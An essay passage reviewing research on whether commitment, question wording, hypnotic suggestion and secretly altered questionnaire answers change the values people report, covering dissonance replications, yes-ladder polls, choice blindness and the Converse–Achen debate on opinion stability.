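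Reciprocity is the most plausible explanation for door-in-the-face. The requester appears to make a concession by asking for less, and people feel they should make one in return. In another of Cialdini's 1975 experiments, the technique stopped working when a different person made the smaller request. Hearing about the larger commitment also increased agreement much less than refusing it did, so the contrast between the two requests cannot explain most of the effect.

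The three explanations have different implications for values. If students agree to the zoo trip out of reciprocity or a sense of obligation, how much they care about young offenders may not have changed. The difference between 17 and 50 percent then reflects what they feel they owe the person asking. If self-perception is the cause, the person does change, but mainly in how they see themselves. To find out whether commitment changes someone's view of an issue, researchers have to measure that view as well as compliance.

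### Arguing for a view one rejects

In 1957 Leon Festinger proposed the theory of *cognitive dissonance*, which holds that people find inconsistent thoughts unpleasant and try to remove the inconsistency. Someone who has argued for a policy they oppose can do this by opposing it less. In the *induced-compliance* experiment, researchers get people to write an essay against their own view and then ask for their opinion again. According to most versions of the theory, opinions should change more when people feel free to refuse, because people who were ordered to write the essay can blame the order.

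Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper ran a well-known induced-compliance experiment in 1983 with 30 students who opposed an alcohol ban on campus. They found a very large effect (d = 2.40), but each group had only ten people. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues based a later experiment on it, with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024).

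In most of the laboratories, students read that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees and that a committee wanted arguments in favour. Some of them were simply told to write. Others heard that it was "completely up to you", gave their agreement aloud and signed a form. A third group was also free to refuse, but wrote about other policies that the university might look into. Most students had already given their opinion of the fee rise about two weeks earlier. These are the averages, where 1 means strongest opposition to the policy and 9 strongest support:

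| Essay | Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | Opinion weeks before | Opinion after the essay | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the policy, free to refuse | 6.50 | 1.60 | 2.60 | 1.00 |
| For the policy, told to write | 4.44 | 1.66 | 2.66 | 0.97 |
| On other policies, free to refuse | 6.91 | 1.62 | 2.14 | 0.47 |

The freedom to refuse made no detectable difference to students' opinions after the essay (d = −0.03, with a margin of error from −0.10 to 0.04). The students who were free to refuse did feel freer, so the instructions had worked at least in part.

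Students who wrote in favour of the policy ended up about half a point more favourable to it than those who wrote about other policies (d = 0.26). They were still firmly against it, with an average of 2.6 out of 9. The students who wrote about other policies also moved by half a point, possibly because they too had read that the university was seriously considering the change.

Vaidis and colleagues discuss several explanations for the essay's effect. One is that inconsistency alone causes dissonance, whether or not people have a choice. This fits the finding that students who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted than the others. But among those who were free to refuse, the most uncomfortable students were the least favourable to the policy afterwards. If discomfort had driven the change, one might expect the opposite. A dissonance theorist could reply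 that changing one's mind relieves the discomfort, so those who still felt it were the ones who hadn't changed. The experiment did not track discomfort over time, so we can't tell whether this happened.

Writing the essay could also have persuaded the students. Someone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons to raise fees may find one or two of them convincing without feeling any discomfort. This would fit the belief-sampling account of survey answers, since the students gave their opinion immediately after writing, when arguments in favour were unusually easy to recall. Nobody asked them again a week later, so it is unclear whether the half-point change reflected a new view of tuition fees or a temporary effect.

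### The dispute over the replication

*When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) describes the main criticisms of the experiment and replies to them. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that students who were told to write still felt moderately free, more so than in most earlier studies. Both groups might therefore have experienced dissonance, which would explain why both changed equally. Pauer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued for the policy, those who felt freer were more favourable to it afterwards.

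Sleegers and colleagues answer that nine earlier studies reported even higher perceived choice among people told to write, and their authors still interpreted the results as support for the theory. They also point out that the reanalysis shows only a correlation. A student who feels strongly about fees may both resent having to write the essay and refuse to change position, without one causing the other.

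The first objection is reasonable, but it doesn't support the large effects reported in the earlier literature. If both groups that argued for the policy experienced dissonance, the right comparison is with the students who wrote about other policies. That comparison gives an effect of 0.26, or 0.31 when measured by change in opinion. Two earlier meta-analyses of the induced-compliance experiment had found averages of 0.81 and 0.51. Part of the 0.26 may also come from the arguments themselves rather than from dissonance.

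The critics also suggested that the effect had been weakened by the COVID-19 pandemic, an unrelated task before the essay, or the length of the essay. Sleegers and colleagues reply that if a short task beforehand can remove dissonance, then dissonance should rarely occur in daily life, where people are always doing something beforehand. They accept that one failed experiment doesn't refute the theory, which also rests on other kinds of study.

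Their best argument is that the earlier studies were too small. They reviewed 104 studies of this type, and those other than their own averaged about 17 people per group. A study needs 86 per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology, and none of the earlier ones had that many. Studies this small tend to reach statistical significance only when chance exaggerates the effect, so publication bias could make the average published effect far too large.

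The replication therefore weakly supports the claim that commitment changes what people value. People who argue for a view they reject become slightly less opposed to it for at least a few minutes, and whether they chose to argue for it doesn't seem to matter.

### A yes ladder from a television comedy

A *yes ladder* is a series of questions that are easy to answer yes to, leading up to the one that matters. The best-known example comes from the BBC comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*, in which the civil servant Sir Humphrey Appleby gets his colleague Bernard Woolley to support national service with one series of questions and to oppose it with another. (Hypnotists have a similar technique, called a yes set.)

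The polling company Ipsos tried both series on the British public in February 2024, with 1,079 people aged 16 to 75 in each group. The questions and full results are in Ipsos' *Yes, Prime Minister* (2024). These are the shares who said yes, with the questions slightly shortened:

| Series leading to support | Yes | Series leading to opposition | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about young people without jobs? | 52% | Worried about the danger of war? | 63% |
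| Worried about the rise in teenage crime? | 81% | Worried about the growth of armaments? | 73% |
| Is there a lack of discipline in comprehensive schools? | 72% | Is there a danger in giving young people guns and teaching them how to kill? | 79% |
| Would young people welcome some authority and leadership? | 59% | Is it wrong to force people to take up arms against their will? | 79% |
| In favour of reintroducing national service? | 45% | Oppose reintroducing national service? | 48% |

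Of the group asked whether they were in favour of national service, 38 percent said no, as did 34 percent of the group asked whether they were opposed to it. A newspaper could report that more people supported national service than opposed it, or the reverse, depending on which result it used. Ipsos' *Yes Prime Minister, questionnaire design matters* attributes the difference both to how the final question was asked and to the questions before it.

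The poll can't separate these two influences, because the final question was reversed at the same time as the series changed. A small amount of acquiescence could have produced the whole result. Ipsos doesn't make the following calculation, but it needs only the published figures. Suppose the earlier questions had no effect. Let *f* be the share of people who favour national service, *o* the share who oppose it, and *a* the share who say yes to whichever version they get. Then:

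- Asked whether they are in favour, *f* + *a* say yes and *o* say no.
- Asked whether they are opposed, *o* + *a* say yes and *f* say no.

So *a* is the share who said yes to "in favour" minus the share who said no to "oppose", which is 45 − 34 = 11 percent. It is also 48 − 38 = 10 percent. The unrounded counts give 10.2 and 9.7 percent, so about one person in ten is enough:

| Type of respondent | Share | Answer to "in favour?" | Answer to "oppose?" |
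|---|---|---|---|
| Favours national service | 35% | Yes | No |
| Opposes national service | 38% | No | Yes |
| Says yes to either | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Doesn't know | 17% | Don't know | Don't know |

This population would match Ipsos's published percentages to within a point whatever the questions before the last one were about. The two estimates of *a* agree only because both groups had nearly the same share of "don't know" answers, so their agreement is no evidence that acquiescence was the cause. The opposite assumption, that nobody said yes out of habit, fits just as well. In that case, support was 45 percent after one series and 34 percent after the other, and the earlier questions caused the entire difference.

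Acquiescence and the earlier questions may well have both contributed. In YouGov's experiment on help for Ukraine, acquiescence seemed to add 5 to 7 points. If it added as much here, the earlier questions would account for 3 to 5 of the 10 points, which is about the size of the sampling error (roughly 4 points). The effect of the earlier questions could also be larger than 10 points if many people said no to both versions, as some do when one question asks about allowing something and another about forbidding it.

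The poll also asked nobody the final question on its own. Even if the two series changed people's answers, the poll can't show whether one raised support, the other lowered it, or both. To find out, a pollster would need six groups, with each of the two versions of the final question following the supportive series, the hostile series or no series, and would then compare the groups that got the same version.

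Such an experiment would still not show that saying yes to the earlier questions changed the final answer. The hostile series mentions guns, killing and compulsion, which are reasons to oppose national service whether or not people have just agreed with anything. This is emphasis framing, and it could work equally well if people only read a paragraph about those subjects. A test of commitment would have to compare people who answer the questions with people who only read them.

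The results also suggest that few people were led along as easily as Bernard. Only 52 percent of the first group said yes to the question about jobs, so at most 52 percent can have said yes to all four questions leading to support. In that group, 67 percent of people aged 18 to 24 were worried about young people without jobs, compared with 44 percent of those aged 65 to 75. Yet only 30 percent of the younger people favoured national service, compared with 54 percent of the older ones. Each age group had only about 135 people, but their 24-point difference in support is more than twice the 10-point difference between the two series. People's existing views probably affected their answers more than the preceding questions did.

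### Asking for an opinion beforehand

Researchers often want to ask people for an opinion twice, before and after giving them information, because this measures the effect of the information much more precisely. But people who have stated an opinion may feel bound by it. In 2021 Scott Clifford, Geoffrey Sheagley and Spencer Piston tested this in six experiments and found no significant difference between asking once and asking twice.

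In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran a larger test with 13,163 American adults from three survey panels. Each person took part in six experiments, answering once in two chosen at random and twice in the other four. In three of the experiments, those who answered twice gave their opinion before and after reading new information. In the other three, they answered one version of a question and later another, for example about spending on "welfare" and then on "assistance to the poor".

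These are the results from the one panel that recruited people by random sampling. Each figure is the difference that the information or wording made, in points on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Experiment | Asked once | Asked twice |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that foreign aid is about 1 percent of the budget | 8.9 | 6.5 |
| Saying which party supports importing medicines | 12.5 | 5.5 |
| Favourable or unfavourable information about genetically modified organisms | 16.2 | 12.9 |
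| "Assistance to the poor" or "welfare" | 20.2 | 15.9 |
| Affirmative action for women or for racial minorities | 9.5 | 7.9 |
| An opioid clinic two miles away or a quarter of a mile away | 11.3 | 10.1 |

Across all three panels, the effect of the information was smaller in 16 of the 18 comparisons when people answered twice. The average reduction was 20 percent, with a margin of error from about 12 to 29 percent. Giving an earlier answer does seem to make people slightly less responsive to the information, but one would expect a much larger reduction if they felt strongly bound by what they had said a few minutes earlier.

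The experiments with two wordings need more careful interpretation, because the average for people who answered twice includes their first answers, which nothing on the same subject had influenced. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show how this affects the average. If τ is the difference between the two wordings among first answers, the difference among second answers is τ + δ, where δ depends on how differently the two versions carry over into the next answer. With equal numbers in each order, the average over both rounds is τ + δ/2.

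For "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", τ is about 20.2 and the average over both rounds is 15.9. If carryover explains the whole reduction, δ is about −8.6 and the difference between the wordings was only about 12 points among second answers. People may have wanted to be consistent. Alternatively, seeing both versions may have made them realise that the questions are about much the same thing, in which case the second answer may be the better-considered one.

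In the same formula, δ is zero if both versions raise the next answer by the same amount, so the comparison between wordings cannot detect that shift. The experiments with new information have a similar limit. If being asked about foreign aid made everyone more favourable to it, support would rise equally among people who read about the budget and those who didn't. Jordan and colleagues can therefore say that an earlier question reduces the effect of what comes next, but not whether the question itself raised or lowered support.

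The formula also helps to explain why the 2021 experiments found no effect. Liu and Zhang took the data from one of them, with 453 people, and artificially lowered some of the second answers by 0.2 points on a three-point scale, but the usual statistical test for carryover did not detect the change. A study of that size can easily miss a real effect of the kind that appeared with 13,163 people.

To see whether a wish to be consistent caused the reduction, Jordan and colleagues asked people in the three information experiments whether their opinion had changed since earlier in the survey. Answering beforehand reduced the effect of the information by 54 percent among those who described the change or lack of change correctly, but by only 2 percent among the others. This is what one would expect if people have to remember their earlier answer to stick to it.

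But the comparison is biased, as Jordan and colleagues warn, because it is easier to be right about an opinion that hasn't changed. By their counts, 83 percent of the people who were correct had given the same answer twice, compared with 42 percent of the others. The information would therefore seem to affect the first group less even if nobody cared about being consistent. The reduction was also slightly larger when more questions separated the two answers, which counts against memory as the cause because the first answer should then have been harder to remember. That result is uncertain too, since the questions in between included other experiments that asked for opinions twice.

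In the information experiments, 30 percent of the second answers differed from the first. Half of the people whose answers changed said their opinion had stayed about the same, and another 11 percent thought it had moved in the opposite direction. Some may have thought a small shift didn't count as a change of opinion. But many had probably never noticed the difference or had forgotten their earlier answer, in which case they couldn't have felt bound by it.

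## Experiments in which the questioner supplies the answer: hypnotic suggestion and altered replies

In the experiments that asked for an opinion twice, many people seemed not to notice that their second answer differed from their first. Someone who doesn't remember their own answer may accept one that another person supplies. Hypnotists try to supply answers through the form of a question. Psychologists in Sweden supplied them more directly, by secretly altering people's answers on a questionnaire and then asking them to explain the altered answers.

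### Binds, presupposing questions and yes sets

A parent who asks "Would you rather put away your toys now or after dinner?" is using what hypnotists call a *bind*, a question in which every answer offered presupposes what the questioner wants accepted. By choosing either time, the child accepts that the toys will be put away. A *presupposing question* does the same without listing options. If a hypnotist asks how much lighter your arm is beginning to feel, you concede that it feels lighter by naming any amount. A *yes set* is a series of statements the listener can't deny, such as "you are sitting in a chair" and "you can hear my voice", followed by the suggestion that they are starting to relax. It resembles the yes ladder in polls, except that the listener only has to agree silently.

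One writer with long experience as a hypnotic subject explains binds in terms of attention. The child looks for an answer only among thoughts that fit the question, and "I want to keep colouring" isn't one of them. The search also takes up attention the child would need to notice that wish. Weighing the options and choosing one then feels much like wanting it. The writer also describes falling into an accidental bind online, when someone asked for examples of choices that had resulted from a certain change of mind. The writer listed several before realising that the true answer was "I don't know which ones did".

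This is first-person testimony, which is weak evidence for the central claim because people cannot observe the thoughts that a question kept them from having. Others who have tried binds report less success. One parent found that even a four-year-old might reject both options, and one hypnotist complained that people are too quick to say "I don't know".

No experiment seems to have tested whether binds or yes sets change what people report valuing. The closest evidence is about memory. In 1975 the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed students a film of a car journey and asked some of them how fast the car was going when it passed the barn, though the film showed no barn. A week later, 17 percent of those students said they had seen one, compared with 3 percent of those whose question hadn't mentioned it. However, the students had little reason to doubt a researcher about her own film. People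 know more about their own wishes than the questioner does, so they may be harder to mislead about them.

A split ballot could test binds fairly easily. A pollster could ask one group whether defence spending should rise this year or next year, and ask another group the same question with "not at all" as a third option. The pollster would then ask everyone whether they wanted spending to rise. Both groups would have thought about the same subject, so any difference in support would come from leaving out "not at all".

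### Suggestibility and the wish to please

Psychologists have studied suggestion itself much more thoroughly. They usually hypnotise people, give them about a dozen suggestions, such as that an arm is too heavy to lift, and count how many take effect. Most people score in the middle, while roughly 10 to 15 percent respond to nearly everything and a similar share to almost nothing. Scores are also stable. When Carlo Piccione, Ernest Hilgard and Philip Zimbardo retested 50 people after 25 years, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.71.

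Wayne Braffman and Irving Kirsch found in 1999 that people responded to suggestions only slightly more after a formal induction, in which the hypnotist tells them to relax and enter hypnosis, than without one. So a questioner might not need a trance to influence someone. But people who take these tests know they are getting suggestions and have agreed to go along with them, unlike someone answering a loaded question in a survey.

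The psychiatrist Martin Orne argued around 1960 that people in experiments try to work out what the researcher wants and then provide it. He called the cues they rely on *demand characteristics*. To find out what hypnosis adds to these cues, he compared hypnotised people with people pretending to be hypnotised. In an experiment he published with Frederick Evans in 1965, five of six hypnotised people obeyed instructions to pick up a venomous snake, reach into acid and throw acid at an assistant, as did all six pretenders. Hidden precautions kept everyone safe. The hypnotised group's obedience was therefore no evidence that hypnosis had given anyone control over them.

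### Disgust on cue

Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, used hypnotic suggestion to change moral judgements. They chose 64 highly hypnotisable people from psychology classes, hypnotised them in small groups, and told them to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word, "take" for half of the groups and "often" for the rest. They also told them to forget the instruction until they got a cue to remember it.

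The participants then read short stories about wrongdoing, supposedly for an unrelated study, and rated each act from 0 to 100 for how wrong and how disgusting it was. One story was about a congressman who, depending on the version, "will take bribes" or "is often bribed". Each person read three stories that contained their word and three that didn't. A second experiment with 94 people added a story with no wrongdoing at all, in which a student named Dan picks topics for discussions at his school. These are the average ratings:

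| Rating | With the person's word | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust, first experiment | 68.0 | 43.1 |
| Wrongness, first experiment | 73.9 | 64.7 |
| Disgust, second experiment | 60.0 | 50.7 |
| Wrongness, second experiment | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| Wrongness of Dan's behaviour | 14.0 | 2.7 |

The effect on wrongness ratings was 9 points in the first experiment and 4 in the second, where it was significant on one statistical test but not on another. Dan's average of 14 is still close to "not at all morally wrong", but some participants condemned him, and one explained, "It just seems like he's up to something."

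Orne's point applies to the disgust ratings, because the researchers had told people to feel disgusted. It applies less clearly to the wrongness ratings, since nobody had asked for harsher moral judgements and the stories seemed to belong to a different study. But there was no comparison group of people pretending to be hypnotised. Wheatley and Haidt also analysed only people who didn't remember the instruction, to exclude anyone who knew why they felt disgusted. This left out 19 of the 64 people in the first experiment. But forgetting was part of the suggestion, so the exclusion may also have selected the people most eager to comply.

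Researchers have more often induced disgust by other means, such as bad smells or tastes. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin's 2015 meta-analysis found that this had an average effect on moral judgement of only d = 0.11, which fell to about zero after correction for publication bias. *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* reported large direct replications that failed to support a related claim, that feeling clean makes people judge less severely. Hypnosis may produce stronger disgust than a smell does, but it is at least as likely that the original hypnosis experiments overestimated the effect.

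Even if the effect is real, it differs from the order effect in the reporters experiment. An American who agrees to admit Russian reporters after thinking about fairness has a reason they can stand by, whereas a person who learned that the word "often" had made Dan seem sinister would probably withdraw their rating.

### A questionnaire that reverses itself

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, and sometimes handed them the rejected photograph as the one they had picked. Many people didn't notice and went on to explain why they had chosen it. The researchers called this *choice blindness*. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, extended it to moral views with a trick borrowed from stage magic. They stopped 160 people in a park and gave each of them a survey on a clipboard:

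1. The participant rates 12 moral statements on two pages, from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some of the statements on the first page are on a lightly glued slip of paper, which covers a printed set with the opposite meaning.
2. When the participant folds the first page behind the clipboard, the slip sticks to a patch of stronger glue and comes off.
3. The experimenter asks the participant to turn back, read three answers aloud and explain them. The ratings are still in the participant's own handwriting, but two of them now stand beside a reversed statement. Someone who agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now seems to have agreed that it should be permitted.
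4. To prevent misunderstanding, the experimenter sums up the position with a question such as "So you do agree that...?"
5. Afterwards the experimenter asks whether anything seemed odd, then reveals the trick and asks whether the participant had suspected it.

About half the participants got abstract principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible, and corrected 44 percent of the reversals. The others got issues then in the Swedish news and corrected 50 percent. Both figures include people who claimed only afterwards that they had noticed something.

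The best-known result is that 69 percent of people missed at least one reversal. But most people had two chances to miss one, and only about 53 percent of the reversals went uncorrected. These figures imply that roughly 37 percent of people missed both, 32 percent missed one, and 31 percent caught both. About a third of participants therefore noticed one reversed opinion and accepted another within a few minutes, which suggests that people don't divide neatly into those with real opinions and those without.

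People also defended the reversed views. Independent raters, who read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers, judged that 53 percent of participants had argued unequivocally against their own earlier position at least once. On average, a missed reversal moved a person's position by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People missed 31 percent of the reversals even when they had marked the most extreme answers, 1 or 9.

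People who missed a reversal may have had reasons on both sides of the issue, and the reversal may have changed which reasons they looked for, as the account based on unsettled considerations would predict. Hall and colleagues resist two more drastic conclusions, that these people have no real attitude or that the rating scale is meaningless. The issues were prominent and the survey was an ordinary one, so either conclusion would also discredit most other surveys.

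### Whether altered answers change a vote

Three later studies tested whether altered answers affect people's broader political views. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, approached voters before the 2010 Swedish election. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, adapted their method for the 2015 presidential election in Argentina, on the street and online. Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, used a version of it before the 2016 American election.

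In all three studies, the researchers altered some of each person's answers and then presented an overall score. In Sweden and Argentina, the score put people on the opposite side from the one they meant to vote for. In the United States, people compared Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits such as "trustworthy", and their score usually classed participants as "open-minded" between the two.

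| Study | People with altered answers | Altered answers not corrected | Effect on broader views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, face to face | 113 | 78% | Voting intention moved 16 points out of 100 towards the false score, compared with 2 towards the true score in a control group |
| Argentina, face to face | 56 | 60% | No decided voter switched |
| Argentina, online | 2,472 | 55% | 5.0% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% in a control group (not significant) |
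| United States, face to face | 69 | 88% | No significant change in how competent the candidates seemed |
| United States, online | 405 | 59% | No significant change in which candidate people favoured |

In the face-to-face studies in Sweden and the United States, the percentages cover only the altered answers that people had to explain.

Hall and colleagues report that 48 percent of their Swedish participants were willing to consider changing sides, and contrast this with polls in which about 10 percent of voters were undecided. The comparison is misleading because the 48 percent includes the 18 percent of participants who were undecided from the start, of whom 12 percent stayed undecided and 6 percent chose a side (both as shares of the full sample). Twenty-nine percent gave up a side they had supported, with 10 percent switching to the other side and 19 percent becoming undecided. That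 is still a large effect in the final weeks of a campaign.

This readiness to switch didn't recur in Argentina. The online result is a weak comparison, because people who had corrected every altered answer were still told that a complex algorithm placed them closer to the other candidate, and they had good reason to disbelieve it. The street version was more like the Swedish study, since the researchers added up the answers with each participant's questionnaire in view. If one decided voter in ten had been ready to switch, as in Sweden, a group of 50 would contain no switchers only about once in 200 times, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, though Argentine politics was very polarised at the time. Participants there said that they felt too strongly about the other party to vote for it, or that the questions had missed what mattered to them.

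Milder alterations may partly explain the American null result. The researchers moved answers towards the middle of the scale rather than to the opposite side. A person can accept that both candidates are experienced while still thinking one far more competent. The label was also flattering. In the face-to-face version, 94 percent of people justified the score they were shown, but Strandberg and colleagues suggest they might have resisted if the label had been "wishy-washy".

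In Sweden too, about half of the people whose voting intention didn't change cited their ideological identity or how they had voted before. It seems much easier to get someone to defend a changed answer about petrol tax than to change which party they support. So even if polls on petrol tax and voting intention were equally well designed, the voting poll would be better evidence of something stable in the respondent.

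### A week later

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues tested whether people who defend an altered answer return to their own view as soon as they leave. They ran two experiments at Lund University in Sweden, with 140 and 232 people, mostly young adults. Participants marked their agreement with 12 policy statements on a tablet. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them, two of which the software had moved to the opposite side of the scale. All participants had to state each position, and half also had to explain it. Participants could correct any answer by pressing a button, and they corrected about half of the altered ones.

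Everyone rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and after about a week. The researchers didn't reveal the trick until the end. These are the shares of answers on the opposite side from the person's original one:

| Original answer | First experiment, minutes later | First experiment, a week later | Second experiment, minutes later | Second experiment, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
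| Altered, and the person accepted it | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered, but the person corrected it | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. People accepted alterations mostly on issues where they had felt less confident, and they might have changed more of those answers anyway. Because the software chose at random which answers to alter, the fair comparison is between all altered answers, corrected or not, and all unaltered ones. A week later, about 26 percent of altered answers and 12 percent of unaltered ones were on the other side in the first experiment, and about 27 and 17 percent in the second. The alteration therefore put an extra 10 to 14 answers in every 100 on the other side. After a week, the average shift towards the false answer was 5 to 7 points on a 100-point scale, down from 12 or 13 a few minutes after the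 alteration.

This is much better evidence of lasting change than the essay experiments on cognitive dissonance, where nobody measured opinions later. But a week is a short time, and participants may have remembered the altered answer as their own and repeated it. In that case they had acquired a false belief about what they thought, and they might abandon the new answer in a serious argument or when voting.

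Strandberg and colleagues also conclude that explaining an altered answer makes the change in view larger. Among accepted answers, people who had given reasons moved about 10 points further than people who had only stated the position. But those who had to give reasons also corrected more alterations (53 versus 44 percent in the first experiment, 56 versus 46 in the second). The alterations they still accepted may have been on issues where they were especially unsure, which would make them look more changeable. Among all altered answers, corrected or not, explaining added only about 3 points, which wasn't significant in either experiment. Among accepted answers, the length of the explanation made no difference. Arguing for a view may well strengthen it, but these experiments are weaker evidence for that than they first appear.

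### Politeness, inattention and half-noticed changes

Participants who notice an alteration may be too polite or embarrassed to mention it. Hall and colleagues tried to prevent this in the 2012 study by telling people that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their opinions. People could also easily save face by saying they had misread the question, as those who made corrections usually did. Most of the others seemed surprised when they learned of the trick. But the researchers judged that surprise themselves, and a person who has just defended an opinion they didn't hold may find it easier to act surprised than to admit having noticed.

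The online studies are a better check on whether politeness explains the results, because nobody was watching. In Argentina, people missed or accepted 55 percent of alterations online and 60 percent face to face, so an interviewer's presence seems to have made little difference. The gap was much larger in the United States, with 59 percent online and 88 percent face to face, and politeness could account for some of it. Strandberg and colleagues offer several other reasons. It is easier to believe that a website has lost an answer than that a paper form has rewritten itself. The online participants also reviewed their answers without having to defend each one aloud, were told to look for effects of question order, and took part closer to the election. Politeness is even less likely to explain the answers that were still on the opposite side from the originals a week later, when participants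 were only filling in a form.

The original answers in the 2018 experiments were not just the result of inattention, but contained a good deal of real opinion that could be reversed. After a week, unaltered answers stayed on the same side 83 to 88 percent of the time, whereas random marks would have done so only about half the time.

People may instead have paid too little attention when they reviewed their answers. In 2012 the researchers changed the statement but not the mark, so someone who trusted the mark could have skimmed past a word like "permitted". In 2018 they moved the mark instead. People accepted about half the alterations both times, even though they had to read each statement aloud and say whether they agreed. Misreading a reversed word can't explain both results, because the 2018 statements were unchanged. In the second 2018 experiment, people who did better on a short test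 of careful reasoning corrected more alterations, so attention or memory probably plays some part.

Forgetting the original rating doesn't fully explain why people accept an altered one. A person who firmly opposes email surveillance can see that the altered rating is wrong without remembering what they marked. Someone whose view is less firm can reasonably trust their own handwriting as good evidence of what they think. This fits Bem's self-perception theory.

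Alterations should then be hardest to notice when people have no settled view. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports such a case from a study of human feedback, the comparisons companies use to train AI systems. People compared unfamiliar texts, and they failed to notice 91 percent of the secret swaps the experimenter made to their preferences. Wu also tested fifteen language models as judges. They rarely missed a swap when their earlier reasoning was still available to them, but missed more than half when it was removed.

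People may partly notice an alteration even when they don't correct it. Hall and colleagues point out that if moral judgements came from gut feelings, as Haidt has argued, a reversed statement should have felt wrong. Rieznik and colleagues found signs that it sometimes does. In their online study, people reported how confident they were in each answer before they had the chance to change it. Average confidence was 74 out of 100 for altered answers that people did not correct, and 80 for unaltered answers at a similar point on the scale. Among the 816 people who corrected neither of their two altered answers, 60 percent were less confident in both of them than in either of the two unaltered ones, compared with the one in six expected by chance.

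Part of that second result is an artefact, because the software always moved answers close to the middle of the scale, where people tend to be less confident. The comparison of 74 with 80 takes this into account. Rieznik and colleagues call the drop "unconscious detection", but it could also come from people who suspected a mistake and didn't bother to correct it. Either way, people kept some of their original view after the alteration, and a survey that recorded only the final answer would not have shown this.

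In the Argentine data, people corrected only about 25 percent of alterations to answers they had held weakly, and far more when they had agreed or disagreed strongly. They were also better at catching alterations on the issues on which their own side had built its case, which were welfare and the distribution of wealth for supporters of the governing party and government corruption for opposition voters.

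## Studies that ask again or let people reconsider

A person who already holds a value should report it again when asked weeks later, and also when the question is worded differently. There is no such reason to expect people to repeat an answer they made up on the spot. Asking the same people again can therefore test the three accounts in a way that a split ballot can't.

Asking the same question twice cannot fully test whether people already held the values they report, because a person who builds an answer from the question may build the same answer next month, or remember the first one. People with unsettled considerations should fall between those who hold a settled value and those who build an answer from the question, with answers that vary from one occasion to the next but lean one way over many.

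### Opinions that did not return

Philip Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, used a survey that asked the same Americans the same political questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Party loyalty was far more stable than opinion on any policy.

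Converse found that people's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third just as well as their answers in the second did. If people had been changing their minds, their opinions should have drifted further from the original as the gap between interviews grew. For example, if 65 percent stay on the same side over each two-year gap and the rest switch, about 55 percent should be on their original side after four years, but he found no such decline.

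Converse concluded that some respondents had a firm opinion that never changed, while the others answered more or less at random. Political scientists call the random answers *non-attitudes*. This model fitted almost perfectly for a question on whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power, and Converse estimated that fewer than 20 percent of the electorate had a real opinion on it. The model fitted other questions less well, which he attributed to a small third group who had really changed their minds.

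Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that most people have stable opinions, and that their answers change because vague questions measure those opinions inaccurately. After correcting for this measurement error, he estimated that opinions were very stable. He also found that education and interest in politics explained little of the instability in answers.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart. Suppose that opinion is evenly divided, and compare a population in which 30 percent have firm views and the rest toss a coin with one in which everybody has a firm view but reports the wrong side 23 percent of the time:

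| Gives the same answer | 30% have firm views, 70% toss a coin | Everyone has a firm view but misreports it 23% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Twice in a row | 65% | 65% |
| Three times in a row | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Four times in a row | 39% | 36% |

Converse had three interviews, which can't distinguish the populations at all in this simplified case. The last column also fits people with unsettled considerations. Someone with 77 percent of their considerations on one side, who answers from whichever comes to mind first, would give the same answers as someone with a firm view answering a bad questionnaire.

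Converse had expected the complaint that the questions were bad. He answered that politicians were arguing about these issues, so people who couldn't respond meaningfully in an interview probably had the same trouble following the debate. He also found that people who had brought up a topic themselves elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers on it, approaching the stability of party loyalty. This counts against the idea that the questions were bad for everyone, although people who know a subject may also be better at guessing what a vague question means.

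### What averaging many questions does

If measurement error makes people's answers unstable, averaging their answers to several questions should help, because random errors cancel out. In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) averaged people's answers to many questions on the same broad subject, such as government's role in the economy. The more questions they averaged, the more stable people's positions became, until those positions were almost as stable as party loyalty. The averages predicted votes for president much better than single questions did.

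The two populations in the table can show how this works. Score each answer +1 for one side and −1 for the other, and average a person's answers to *k* questions. Suppose that the errors on different questions are independent and that people with firm views lean the same way on all of them. The correlation between a person's averages on two occasions is then

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7/*k*)

where 0.3 is the lasting variation between people and 0.7 is the random variation in a single answer, which averaging divides by *k*. The formula is the same for both populations, but the share of people whose majority answer is on the same side both times is very different:

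| Questions averaged | Correlation, either population | Same side twice, if everyone has a view | Same side twice, if 70% toss coins on every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 65% | 65% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 85% | 65% |
| 21 | 0.90 | 99% | 65% |

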